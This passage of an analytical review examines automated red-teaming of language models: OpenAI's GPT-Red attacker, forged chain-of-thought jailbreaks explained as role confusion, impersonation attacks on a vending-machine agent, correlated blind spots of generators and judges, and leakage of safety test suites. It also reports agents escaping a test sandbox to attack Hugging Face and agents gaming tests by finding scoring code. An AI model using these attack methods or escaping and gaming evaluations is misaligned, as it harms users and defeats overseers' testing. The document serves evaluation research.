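To show that this worked, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed models and replayed the attacks that had beaten each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the attacker had found different strategies for different models. Another possible explanation is that some models are harder to break than others. In a similar test of human attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to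 81% of the time. Attacks from a single family could produce the same pattern if only the more elaborate versions worked on the stronger models. OpenAI does not report the number of strategy families found for each model, which would help settle the question.

The training rules also limit what GPT‑Red can discover. People design the scenarios and the types of goal. In the jailbreak scenarios, OpenAI rejects attacks that do not resemble plausible user conversations. This filter keeps the generator from earning rewards for nonsense, but it would also exclude a new kind of attack that looked strange.

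Some of what the search finds is new but of little use. OpenAI reports that its attackers commonly exploit ambiguities in the rules of a test. In one example, the target's instructions banned symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese because the scoring program would count the characters as a violation. The attacker probably learned this from feedback rather than from any description of the test, but it had found a flaw in the scoring, not a danger to users.

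### The comparison with people

Gray Swan's arena ran for about three weeks in late 2025 and offered $40,000 in prizes. Entrants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and then submit the attack for judging. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to conceal the attack from the user.

OpenAI built an internal copy of the arena and had its own models write new attacks against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

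GPT-5.5 is a useful baseline for GPT‑Red because OpenAI trained GPT‑Red from it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target. Its success rate rose significantly once it could test drafts, and GPT‑Red did better still. GPT‑Red tended to make more test queries, but it also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number, so training helped. Much of the advantage over people therefore came from testing and revising, which doesn't require new ideas.

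The 13% figure for people is hard to interpret because OpenAI describes it as a share of scenarios in its announcement but refers to average attack success rates in its paper. It does not seem to be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5's 35%, mentioned earlier, was the lowest such share of any model in the competition, so GPT-5.1's must have been at least that high. The 13% is closer to the success rate per submitted attack, which was 12.8% across all models (8,648 of 67,634). If it is that kind of rate, OpenAI compared an average human attack with the attack GPT‑Red settled on after repeated testing. Counting a scenario as a success if anyone succeeded in it would narrow the gap, but it is unclear by how much.

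The requirement to conceal the attack may also matter. Dziemian and colleagues found that, of the attacks that made the more robust models take the harmful action, only 24% to 46% also met the conditions for the final answer. OpenAI does not say whether its copy of the arena kept those conditions. If the copy dropped them, GPT‑Red had a considerably easier task than the human entrants.

OpenAI cautions that the result does not mean GPT‑Red is universally better than human red teamers, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The arena could not have revealed such a gap, because its organisers fixed the scenarios and goals in advance. A generator could also reach 84% with one effective family of attacks, so the figure is weak evidence of novelty.

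Two other tests provide some evidence that GPT‑Red can work outside its training scenarios. In one, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Although the setting was new to GPT‑Red, at least one of these attacks relied on an old idea, impersonating someone in authority. It used false data to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

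The other test used ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, with three runs for each attacker. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier tasks but stopped making progress on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to make progress. Training seems to have made GPT-Red better at difficult cases, whether or not it used new strategies.

### The forged chain of thought

The best-known claim that a generator invented a new kind of attack concerns the forged chain of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. The attacker inserts text that imitates this reasoning, and the target may then treat the text as its own earlier reasoning and act on a conclusion it never reached.

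OpenAI said that an early version of GPT‑Red had found this "novel class" of attack, whose success rate against GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more. After MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reported the claim, a second team told the magazine that it had developed a very similar attack around the same time. The team had entered its attack in a public contest that OpenAI had organised to find weaknesses in gpt-oss-20b, one of its open models.

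The safety evaluation competition on OpenAI's gpt-oss ran from August 5 to August 26, 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). More than 600 teams and individuals submitted entries. Durner's favourite of the winning teams' presentations was by Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui, who added invented deliberations about a made-up policy to a user's request (*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*).

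OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that GPT‑Red had discovered its version before the other researchers first mentioned theirs in a blog post about the contest. But Ye and Cui must have had a working attack by the contest's entry deadline, so that date matters more for deciding who was first. OpenAI has not published a dated record of GPT‑Red's discovery. It has since added a note to its paper that acknowledges the concurrent work and calls the attack "independently novel" when GPT‑Red found it. This means the attack was new to OpenAI, which can be true even if someone else had the idea earlier.

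Other people were working on similar ideas. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago also attacked gpt-oss-20b with text that imitated compliant reasoning. In late 2025, people used fake reasoning in 13,878 submissions to Gray Swan's arena. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies, at 4.3%, though the average for all attempts was not much lower, at 3.2%. Most of the models in the arena had reasoning turned off, so these results may not apply to models that reason before they act.

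Whether the forged chain of thought is a new family of attack depends on why it works. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that it exploits the same flaw as many older attacks. Chatbots use hidden labels to separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages, outside data and the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that models largely ignore these labels and infer the source of a text from how it sounds.

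To test this, they placed identical passages under five labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise each label from the target model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. When they applied it to forged reasoning inside user messages, it gave the forgeries an average 79% probability of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning.

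When another model rewrote each forgery to make the same argument without imitating the target's style, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since forgeries with absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and those with plausible ones 63%. These results are strong evidence that the attack works because it imitates the target's style, not because of the reasons it gives.

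The same explanation fitted ordinary prompt injections. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the target's internal activity least resembled its response to a real user's message, and 70% when the resemblance was strongest. The internal measurements come from four medium-sized models, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of prompt injection work the same way.

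On this account, the forged chain of thought is a new use of an old idea, impersonating a trusted source. Attackers had long pretended to be the user or the operator, but they could not imitate a model's private reasoning until chatbots recently began to produce it. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier attacks on models' reasoning, including some from 2025. The discovery therefore looks more like a new combination than a new family of attack. A more detailed classification can still count it separately, as Dziemian and colleagues do when they distinguish fake reasoning from fake user and assistant messages.

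A new combination of known techniques can be as dangerous as a new kind of attack. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests, whether the requests were in their original form or used standard jailbreaks. When Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning, the success rate rose above 80% for three of the models and to between 17% and 52% for the other three, all GPT-5 models. A developer needs to know whether the target model has learned to resist an attack more than whether the attack counts as a new kind.

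The dispute also shows that people could find the idea themselves. Ye and Cui found it without anything like GPT‑Red's computing power, and many entrants in the arena used some form of it. OpenAI has published examples of GPT‑Red's other strategies, but none is clearly a new family of attack or one that people could not have found.

The case is still evidence against the view that generators only rewrite their seeds. OpenAI says the attack emerged through training and only after simpler strategies. But the underlying model's training text may have included descriptions of similar attacks, and OpenAI doesn't report checking for them. A clearer test would use a generator whose training text ended on a known date and see whether it could find families of attacks that people first described after that date.

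### Weak areas and human starting points

MIT Technology Review reports that GPT‑Red is not very good at attacks that require a conversation with the target, though human attackers would find these easy. It is also less capable with images, which can carry planted instructions.

GPT‑Red trained on both multi-turn and image attacks. In some of the jailbreak scenarios that OpenAI describes, the attacker can steer a conversation over several turns before making the harmful request. In the image scenarios, it uses an image generator to alter part of a screenshot or replace a document. A replacement has to preserve the facts the target needs for its original task, so the attacker cannot succeed just by destroying useful information. In one example, GPT‑Red produced a realistic coffee receipt that contained a malicious web address.

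OpenAI says it has trained GPT‑Red less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on other attacks, and plans to expand training on all three. This may reduce these weaknesses. The arena results do not show how serious the weaknesses are, because the arena's single-turn format excluded long conversations. The arena comparison may also have excluded the scenarios that used screenshots, since OpenAI describes the stored human attacks as based on function calls.

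People can also supply an idea and leave GPT‑Red to develop it. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI gives GPT‑Red attacks that people have devised and uses it to find all the variations. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, says GPT‑Red is better than a human red teamer at finding exactly which version works. According to OpenAI's paper, a few examples or some general guidance are enough to steer it towards a chosen strategy.

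Using a generator to vary attacks that people have found is worthwhile whether or not it can invent new families. A person who finds one working attack may not have time to learn which details matter, or which other models and tasks are vulnerable. GPT‑Red can test such variations quickly, and developers can use the results to check that a fix blocks the underlying idea and not just the original wording. But the variations stay close to the human example, so people still need to look for different starting points. Jessica Ji, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told the magazine that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. Testers could sensibly start with the areas where GPT‑Red is weak.

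## Blind spots shared by the generator, the target and the judge

Adding a second generator improves coverage only if it finds failures that the first missed. Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, many developers use the same public data for safety training, and some models start from the same base model. Two generators that share training data or a base model may therefore overlook the same attacks.

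The generator, the target and the judge may have the same gaps. Suppose people in only one region use a certain political insult, and it barely appears in training data. A generator that never learned the insult won't write a request that includes it. If a user asks for a slogan containing the insult, the target may write one because its safety training never covered the term. Even if a tester tried that request, a judge with the same gap would score the slogan as harmless.

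### How correlation limits a second generator

Suppose each of two generators misses a share p of the target's failures, and r is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the share of failures that both generators would miss if their misses were independent. The second term is the covariance, which is r times the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The table shows the result when each generator misses 20% of failures. Its last column uses a simple model in which all generators find or miss failures together in a share r of cases and independently in the rest, so the share of failures that all k generators miss is r·p + (1 − r)·pᵏ.

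| Correlation r | Missed by one generator | Missed by both of two | Missed by all of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second generator finds 8 of the 20 percentage points that the first one missed. Three more generators add only about 2 points, and in this model the missed share never falls below 10%, however many generators are added.

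Testers can estimate r, the correlation between two generators' misses, if they have a list of known failures. If each generator misses 20 out of 100 failures and both miss 12 of them, r is 0.5. The list leaves out failures that nobody has found, so the estimate may make the generators look more independent than they are.

A test records a failure only if the generator triggers it and the judge recognises it. If each independently misses 20% of failures, the test misses 36%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the test misses 28%, because more of them fall on the same failures. The greater danger is that the generator or judge resembles the target, which can raise its miss rate on the inputs that the target mishandles.

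### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

The best general evidence comes from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong options that would tempt almost anyone.

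Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models.

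These percentages can't be used as r in the formula. They cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often two models fail on the same question.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a broader measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is how often two models would choose the same option if each picked answers according to its own probabilities, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy alone would produce. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and the cause is still unclear. Question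 difficulty does not seem to explain the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. If the trend extends to writing attacks, a newer generator's attacks could succeed more often but also overlap more with those from the tester's other generators.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which gives an idea of how slowly extra models can help. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared error may explain only part of the difference.

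### Whether the same jailbreaks break different models

Nobody seems to have measured r for generators of adversarial prompts. That would require running several generators against the same target and comparing what each one missed. Researchers have instead measured whether the same attacks work on different targets, which is a related but different question.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a test of 480 adversarial prompts on three models. On average, 64.8% of attempts succeeded, and 41.7% of the prompts broke all three models. If the models had failed independently with the same average, at most 27% of the prompts would have broken all three. However, one automated judge did the main scoring for all three models, so its mistakes could have inflated the overlap.

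*Manifold of Failure* (2026) sorts attacks into a grid of 625 cells and compares the cells where attacks worked on each of five models. For each pair of models, attacks worked on both in 48% to 69% of the cells where they worked on either. The largest overlap was between Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The three Anthropic models overlapped slightly less with one another than with the other two, so having the same developer was a poor guide to which models fail together. These figures are rough, because the paper also counts cells by how many models were broken in each, and those counts do not add up to 625.

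A larger experiment separated the effect of training data from the effect of sharing a base model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started from 75 small base models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 collections of text. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They then collected 20 answers from each of the 150 resulting models to each of 3,212 jailbreaks and compared how often each jailbreak got past a refusal.

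| What two models had in common | Correlation of per-prompt rates | Second model's rate on the first model's weakest tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99% of the first model's |
| The same text, in a different run | 0.811 | 93% |
| Neither the text nor the run | 0.779 | 92% |

Sharing a pretraining run made two models much more alike than sharing only the pretraining text did. Chang and colleagues found a gap of almost the same size when they replaced the safety data, and the gap also appeared in answers they labelled by hand.

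The correlation of 0.779 between unrelated models is more relevant to shared blind spots. Chang and colleagues point out that all the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks, which would produce some agreement between any two models. All 150 models also had similar safety training, so the study does not show how similar models from different companies would be. The largest had about a billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. The correlation also includes prompts that both models refused, so it is not an estimate of r.

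None of these studies shows that the attacks a model fails to generate are the same ones it is vulnerable to. The link is plausible, since a model can't easily write about something it never learned, but it is still an assumption. A model may also be vulnerable to attacks it could easily write.

### Judges that err in both directions

A judge can count a failed attack as a success or overlook a real one. False successes matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 80% of those but also counts 20% of the failed attacks as successes. The reported success rate is 23%, but only 4 percentage points come from real successes.

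In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared automated judges with a panel of five graduate students. They ran five kinds of attack on four models, using 200 harmful requests from AdvBench. The table shows some of the results, with averages calculated from their 20 combinations of attack and model.

| Judge | Average success rate | ReNeLLM on GPT-4o-mini | CodeChameleon on GPT-4o-mini |
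|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11% | 22.5% | 5% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 70% | 88% | 91% |
| GPT-4 with a rating scale | 39% | 77% | 43% |
| HarmBench classifier | 36% | 64.5% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | 21% | 42% | 6.5% |
| PAIR's judge | 15% | 33% | 2% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 2% | 6% | 0% |

GPT-4 overstated the success rate by 27 percentage points on average, while the Moderation API missed most of the successes that people found. PAIR's judge overstated the rate for some attacks and understated it for others. The averages are approximate because six of the automated judges have identical rates for PAIR attacks on two different models, which suggests a copying error.

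The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Liu and colleagues required an answer to be relevant, detailed and correct, so a vague answer to a harmful request did not count. A judge that checks only for harmful content would count many such answers as successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a looser standard, counting compliance as a success even if the instructions would not work, and still finds many false successes. People labelled 6,642 answers that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they judged 78% of these harmless, although its text gives 78% as the harmful share. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance.

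Despite this result, judges may do better than chance in an ordinary test. The sample contains only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it has few of the obvious refusals that judges usually classify correctly. It also excludes the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, so it is little help in estimating how often judges overlook real successes.

The study's evidence of shared errors is more important for choosing judges. One judge was right about 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on answers that the other three all got wrong. Another judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% in the same comparison. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. These drops are direct evidence that judges of adversarial tests get the same answers wrong, and they explain why the judges' average scores did not clearly match human ratings. On some harmful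 goals, the judges nearly all agreed and were consistently wrong.

Repeated attacks make false successes more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per goal, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for judge errors. Testers can reduce the problem by collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if the judge keeps making the same mistake.

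### One model in two roles

A judge that resembles the target may also approve an answer because it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark open-ended answers from 39 models without access to the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models are also more similar to good judges, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

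The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, at 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues similarly found that using a judge model's own answers as the marking key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company.

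Both experiments tested knowledge, which is a different task from judging harmful content. A model that recognises its own style might be lenient, or its safety training might make it stricter than a person would be. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as both targets and judges, and recorded when a model was scoring its own answers. Its 15 conversations were too few to show whether self-judging affected the scores.

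The same model can serve as both generator and judge. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a test by the security firm Dreadnode in which Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 did both. The agent carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%. Without a second judge or human labels, an outsider can't tell how much of that rate reflects how Kimi classifies harmful answers.

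Using the target model as the judge during training does less damage if a different judge scores the final test. Padmakumar and colleagues generally got better generators when the target had both roles in training, and they used other judges for their final tests.

### Topics that generators refuse to attack

Safety training can also stop a generator from writing attacks at all. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary runs, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write them. If testers count refusals as failed attacks, the target looks safer than it is. Suppose they request 1,000 attacks, the generator refuses 850, and none of the remaining 150 succeeds. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2%, but counting the refusals as failed attacks would wrongly lower it to 0.3%.

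Refusals by the generator harm a test most when they cluster in particular topics. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the Dreadnode study, told Help Net Security that highly aligned models decline to prepare attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His team used Kimi for that reason, but had not yet finished its tests on those weapons or on child safety. Because of such refusals, a set of generated attacks can contain hundreds of prompts about minor harms and almost none about the gravest ones, with little effect on the overall success rate.

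The target may refuse the same plain requests that the generator refuses to write, and then omitting them from the test matters little. The omission is much more serious when the generator also refuses to write a disguised version that the target would answer.

Testers usually respond by choosing or training a generator with weaker safeguards. Diao and colleagues depend on such a model and warn that suitable ones could become scarce as safety training improves. Padmakumar and colleagues turned an ordinary safety-trained model into an effective attacker, so scarcity may not seriously hinder testers who can train their own.

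Training a generator on attack examples does not always stop it from refusing. Owiredu-Ashley trained a version of Llama-3.1-70B on 10,724 such examples, and it still refused three times, all while attacking Gemini. The paper reports this as three of ten possible turns, but its other figures imply 41 rounds with Gemini, so the refusals probably had little effect on Gemini's result. In earlier runs, the generator also drifted from its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its insights. A long conversation can therefore include little real testing, even when the log shows that the generator kept writing.

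### When a similar generator is an advantage

The opposing view is that a generator closely related to its target should be better at finding the target's weaknesses than an unrelated one. Chang and colleagues' test of 91 jailbreak templates provides some support for this. The best template for one model was also the best for another copy from the same pretraining run in 67% of pairs, compared with 27% for models trained on the same text in separate runs. A developer could therefore test a close copy of a model and expect most of the findings to apply to the original.

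The advantage may be modest in practice, because the attacks that worked best on one model were still 93% as effective on a model from a separate run, although their exact ranking changed. This result also concerns practice targets, so it doesn't show that a generator can predict its own weaknesses without testing them.

Padmakumar and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained Qwen3-8B to attack various targets, including Qwen3-8B itself. On unfamiliar goals, the version trained against its own base model succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 29.4% for the version that did best in validation and 20.9% for the untrained model. Programs called detectors scored the attacks, so the result does not depend on a judge that resembles the target. But Qwen3-8B was also one of the two models in the final test, so the version trained against it had more relevant practice. The comparison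 is also between individual training runs.

Even if a generator from the target's model family finds more failures than an unrelated one, the failures it misses may be ones that the whole family misses. Success rates count only the failures found, so testers can't use them to check this. Testers could run both generators against the same target and count the failures that only one of them finds. If the unrelated generator has a much lower success rate but finds kinds of failures that the related one never does, testers have a good reason to use both.

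### What mixing model families repairs

Mixing model families works best against problems specific to one model or company. A second generator may agree to write attacks that the first refused, and will probably word its attacks differently. A judge from another family is less likely to favour the target's answers just for resembling its own. Chang and colleagues' results also suggest that separate pretraining runs produce different weaknesses, which gives some reason to expect generators to have different strengths.

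Mixing models from different companies helps much less with gaps that come from shared sources. If the political insult in the earlier example is missing from nearly all web text, a generator from another company won't produce it either. Companies that use the same public safety data may also leave the same kinds of attack out of training. Goel and colleagues found increasing similarity even between models from different developers, and Kim and colleagues warn that using several models is not a cure-all.

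Testers should therefore choose a second generator for the failures it adds, even if it is the weaker attacker. If the generators miss different shares, p and q, the share that both miss is

pq + r·√(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q))

Suppose the first generator misses 20% of failures. Adding a second that also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 12% of failures undiscovered. Adding one that misses 40%, but whose misses are uncorrelated with the first's, leaves only 8%.

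The same reasoning applies to judges, but a vote among several is a poor substitute for checking their verdicts against independent evidence. A program that checks an agent's actions doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but for harmful advice, people have to label a sample of answers. The sample should include answers that every judge accepted as safe, because labelling only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not the failures that all the judges missed.

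## How audit suites leak into training data

Contamination, the presence of test prompts or close derivatives of them in a model's training data, makes an audit suite less reliable for predicting how the model will handle new attacks, because the model may have learned the suite itself. Contamination is harder to interpret in safety testing than in tests of ability, because developers deliberately train models to refuse the kinds of requests that audit suites contain.

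### Routes from a suite to a model

The simplest route is public release. Researchers post a suite on the web, crawlers collect it, and it becomes part of a later model's training text. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements by a model) and found public code repositories for 27 of them.

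One of these benchmarks, JailbreakBench, has a companion repository with 1,803 responses from four models to jailbreaks generated by five attack methods. The repository marks 940 (52%) as successful, and these contain complete harmful answers. Anyone can download the files as plain text, without access controls or a warning about their contents. Users had made eight copies of the repository on the same site, so deleting the original would not remove the material.

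Chu and colleagues worry mainly that attackers could use these files, and they did not test whether any model had trained on them. A leaked ability test usually includes the right answers, so training on it raises a model's score. The effect of training on the JailbreakBench files is less certain. They pair harmful requests with harmful answers, so a model that learned to predict this text might become more likely to comply, but safety training on the same requests would teach it to refuse.

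Researchers also deliberately reuse public attack sets as training material. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a defence built from HarmBench. The researchers wrote several jailbreaks for each request and kept those where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which gave 830 to 1,330 training examples. They tested the model on other suites. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reports training on 100 HarmBench prompts and testing on 100 others. Both studies kept their training and test prompts separate, but anyone who later ran all of HarmBench on either model would be testing it partly on requests it had trained on.

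Reuse can also be accidental. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model on a collection of refusals and tested it on SORRY-Bench, a public suite of 440 basic requests. The training data originally contained 37 of those requests (8%) because both collections drew on the same public safety datasets. The paper removed the 37 and all their variants before testing.

Paraphrased test prompts are harder to find in training data than exact copies. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 on a benchmark after training on reworded test questions. Filters that look for matching words miss such questions. Adversarial prompts are particularly prone to this problem because generators often work from seed prompts. A developer who has a generator rewrite seeds from a public suite for training can produce thousands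 of derivatives without copying a full sentence.

Even a private suite can leak when testers use it, because they have to send the prompts to the company that runs the model. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers sent companies about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. The companies could have trained on these samples, but the estimate doesn't show whether they did. An auditor can ask a company not to keep the prompts but usually can't check whether it complied.

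### Agents that find the answers during a test

An agent can also find test material during the test, from leftover files in its working environment or from the web. Neither a private suite nor a clean training set prevents this if the agent can reach the answers.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI's first account and a later independent investigation differ on whether the agents did this to get the test answers. According to Angulo and colleagues' review of the published accounts, most of the agents had already worked out the correct answers using a method that anyone could recover from the benchmark's published code. Nobody has established whether this affected a reported score.

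An agent could spoil a safety test by searching for the test's code. AgentDojo's code is public, so an agent that found it during a prompt-injection test could learn which actions the scoring program counts as failures. It could then avoid those actions without being any better at recognising planted instructions.

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to what reaches the model and which precautions it defeats. They focused mainly on tests of ability, so the table's examples apply their types to audit suites.

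| Type | What reaches the model | Example for an audit suite | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test prompt, in any wording or language | A HarmBench request in a safety training set | Keep the prompts out of training |
| Derivative | The material the prompt came from | A forum post from which testers took a jailbreak | Track the sources of prompts |
| Temporal | Later events that settle the answer | Rare, since the right response to a harmful request seldom depends on later events | Use questions still unresolved when training ends |
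| Distributional | A pattern common to many test prompts | Thousands of generated attacks with the same fictional framing | Also report results on altered prompts |
| Acquired | Answers found during the test | An agent that finds the suite's code online | Isolate the test and review its logs |

Keeping a test suite private prevents only the direct leakage of its prompts. A new, unpublished prompt could still test a trick that is described many times in the model's training data.

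Testers rarely report which of these routes they checked. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine one ability test in each of 38 documents, including 12 developers' reports on their own models. Only 5% of the documents fully described a check for direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed about whether the acquired type applied to a test, so the figures for that type are less reliable. The coders did not count any checks a document described for its other tests.

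### The effect on an attack success rate

If a share L of a suite has leaked, and attacks succeed at rate s₁ on the leaked prompts and s₂ on the fresh ones, the suite reports

R = L·s₁ + (1 − L)·s₂

Suppose 60% of a suite's prompts have leaked, and leaked prompts succeed 1% of the time while fresh ones succeed 15% of the time. The leaked prompts contribute 0.6 percentage points and the fresh ones 6, so the measured success rate is 6.6%. An attacker with new prompts of the same kind would succeed 15% of the time, more than twice the measured rate.

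Leakage can also reverse a comparison between models. If a second model has never trained on the suite and 10% of attacks on it succeed, it looks worse than the first model (6.6%) but resists new attacks better. Leakage can similarly mislead a developer who compares versions of one model. If the leaked share grows from zero to 60% between versions, the reported attack success rate falls from 15% to 6.6% with no improvement against new attacks.

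A small overlap lowers the reported rate much less. With the same success rates, the 8% overlap that *PsychoSafe* found would lower it only from 15% to 13.8%.

### Learning to refuse or memorising the test

A developer could object that the 1% rate on leaked prompts is what safety training should achieve, since a model should refuse harmful requests even when they appear in a test. An exam no longer measures what students know if they have studied the questions in advance, but a model trained on a list of attacks does resist those attacks.

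The objection is correct about the attacks on the list. Whether the score is misleading depends on what testers infer from it. Angulo and colleagues treat earlier access to a test as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score without the ability the score is meant to measure. Testers can still say that a model resists 500 known attacks after it has been trained on them, but they can say that it resists attacks in general only if what it learned carries over to other attacks.

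Rearranging the formula gives the size of the error:

s₂ − R = L·(s₂ − s₁)

Suppose 60% of the suite has leaked, and training lowers the attack success rate to 1% on the leaked prompts and 2% on fresh ones. The overall rate on the suite is then 1.4%, close to the 2% that a new attacker would achieve. If the fresh rate stays at 15%, the overall rate is 6.6%, which is 8.4 percentage points too low. Testers therefore need to measure the gap between leaked and fresh prompts, using a held-out set or rewritten prompts.

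To create a held-out set, testers can write all the prompts together and publish a random half. The two halves should then be equally difficult, so if the model does much better on the published half, it has probably memorised some of it. If it does equally well on both, it has learned something that applies to similar prompts. The comparison needs enough prompts to be useful. Three successes in 20 held-out attempts is a rate of 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%. With the same rate in 100 independent attempts, the interval runs from about 9% to 23%.

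Testers without a held-out set can rewrite the published prompts, keeping the goal and strategy but changing the wording. If the attack success rate rises sharply, the model may have learned the original wording. The rewritten prompts may also be stronger attacks, so testers should try both versions on a model whose training ended before the suite was published. For example, if rewriting raises the success rate from 20% to 24% on the older model and from 1% to 15% on the newer one, about four points of the newer model's 14-point rise are probably due to stronger attacks and roughly ten to memorisation.

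Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, compared original and altered versions of 89 coding tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. They interpreted the drops as a sign that the models had overfitted to familiar tasks. Without results from a model that had never encountered the originals, it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the altered versions being harder.

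Neither method tests a model against unfamiliar families of attack strategies. A random held-out half contains the same families as the published half, and a rewritten prompt keeps its original strategy. A model could do equally well on both and still fail against a strategy that appears nowhere in the suite. To check for this, testers need a set of attacks from families left out of training.

Published results on whether safety training carries over to unseen prompts are mixed. *HARC* (2026) reports a defence whose training data contained no prompts from the four attack sets used to test it. On one model family, its gains held for all four attacks when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. This suggests that some learning does carry over, although a search for exact matches cannot show how similar the training and test prompts were.

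After training, the *PsychoSafe* model refused 17.0% of the 200 clearly unsafe requests in the XSTest suite, none of which were jailbreaks, down from 59.0% before training. It had learned to refuse well on the topics in its training data but had become worse at refusing outside them. A test suite drawn from the same datasets as the training would have hidden this decline.

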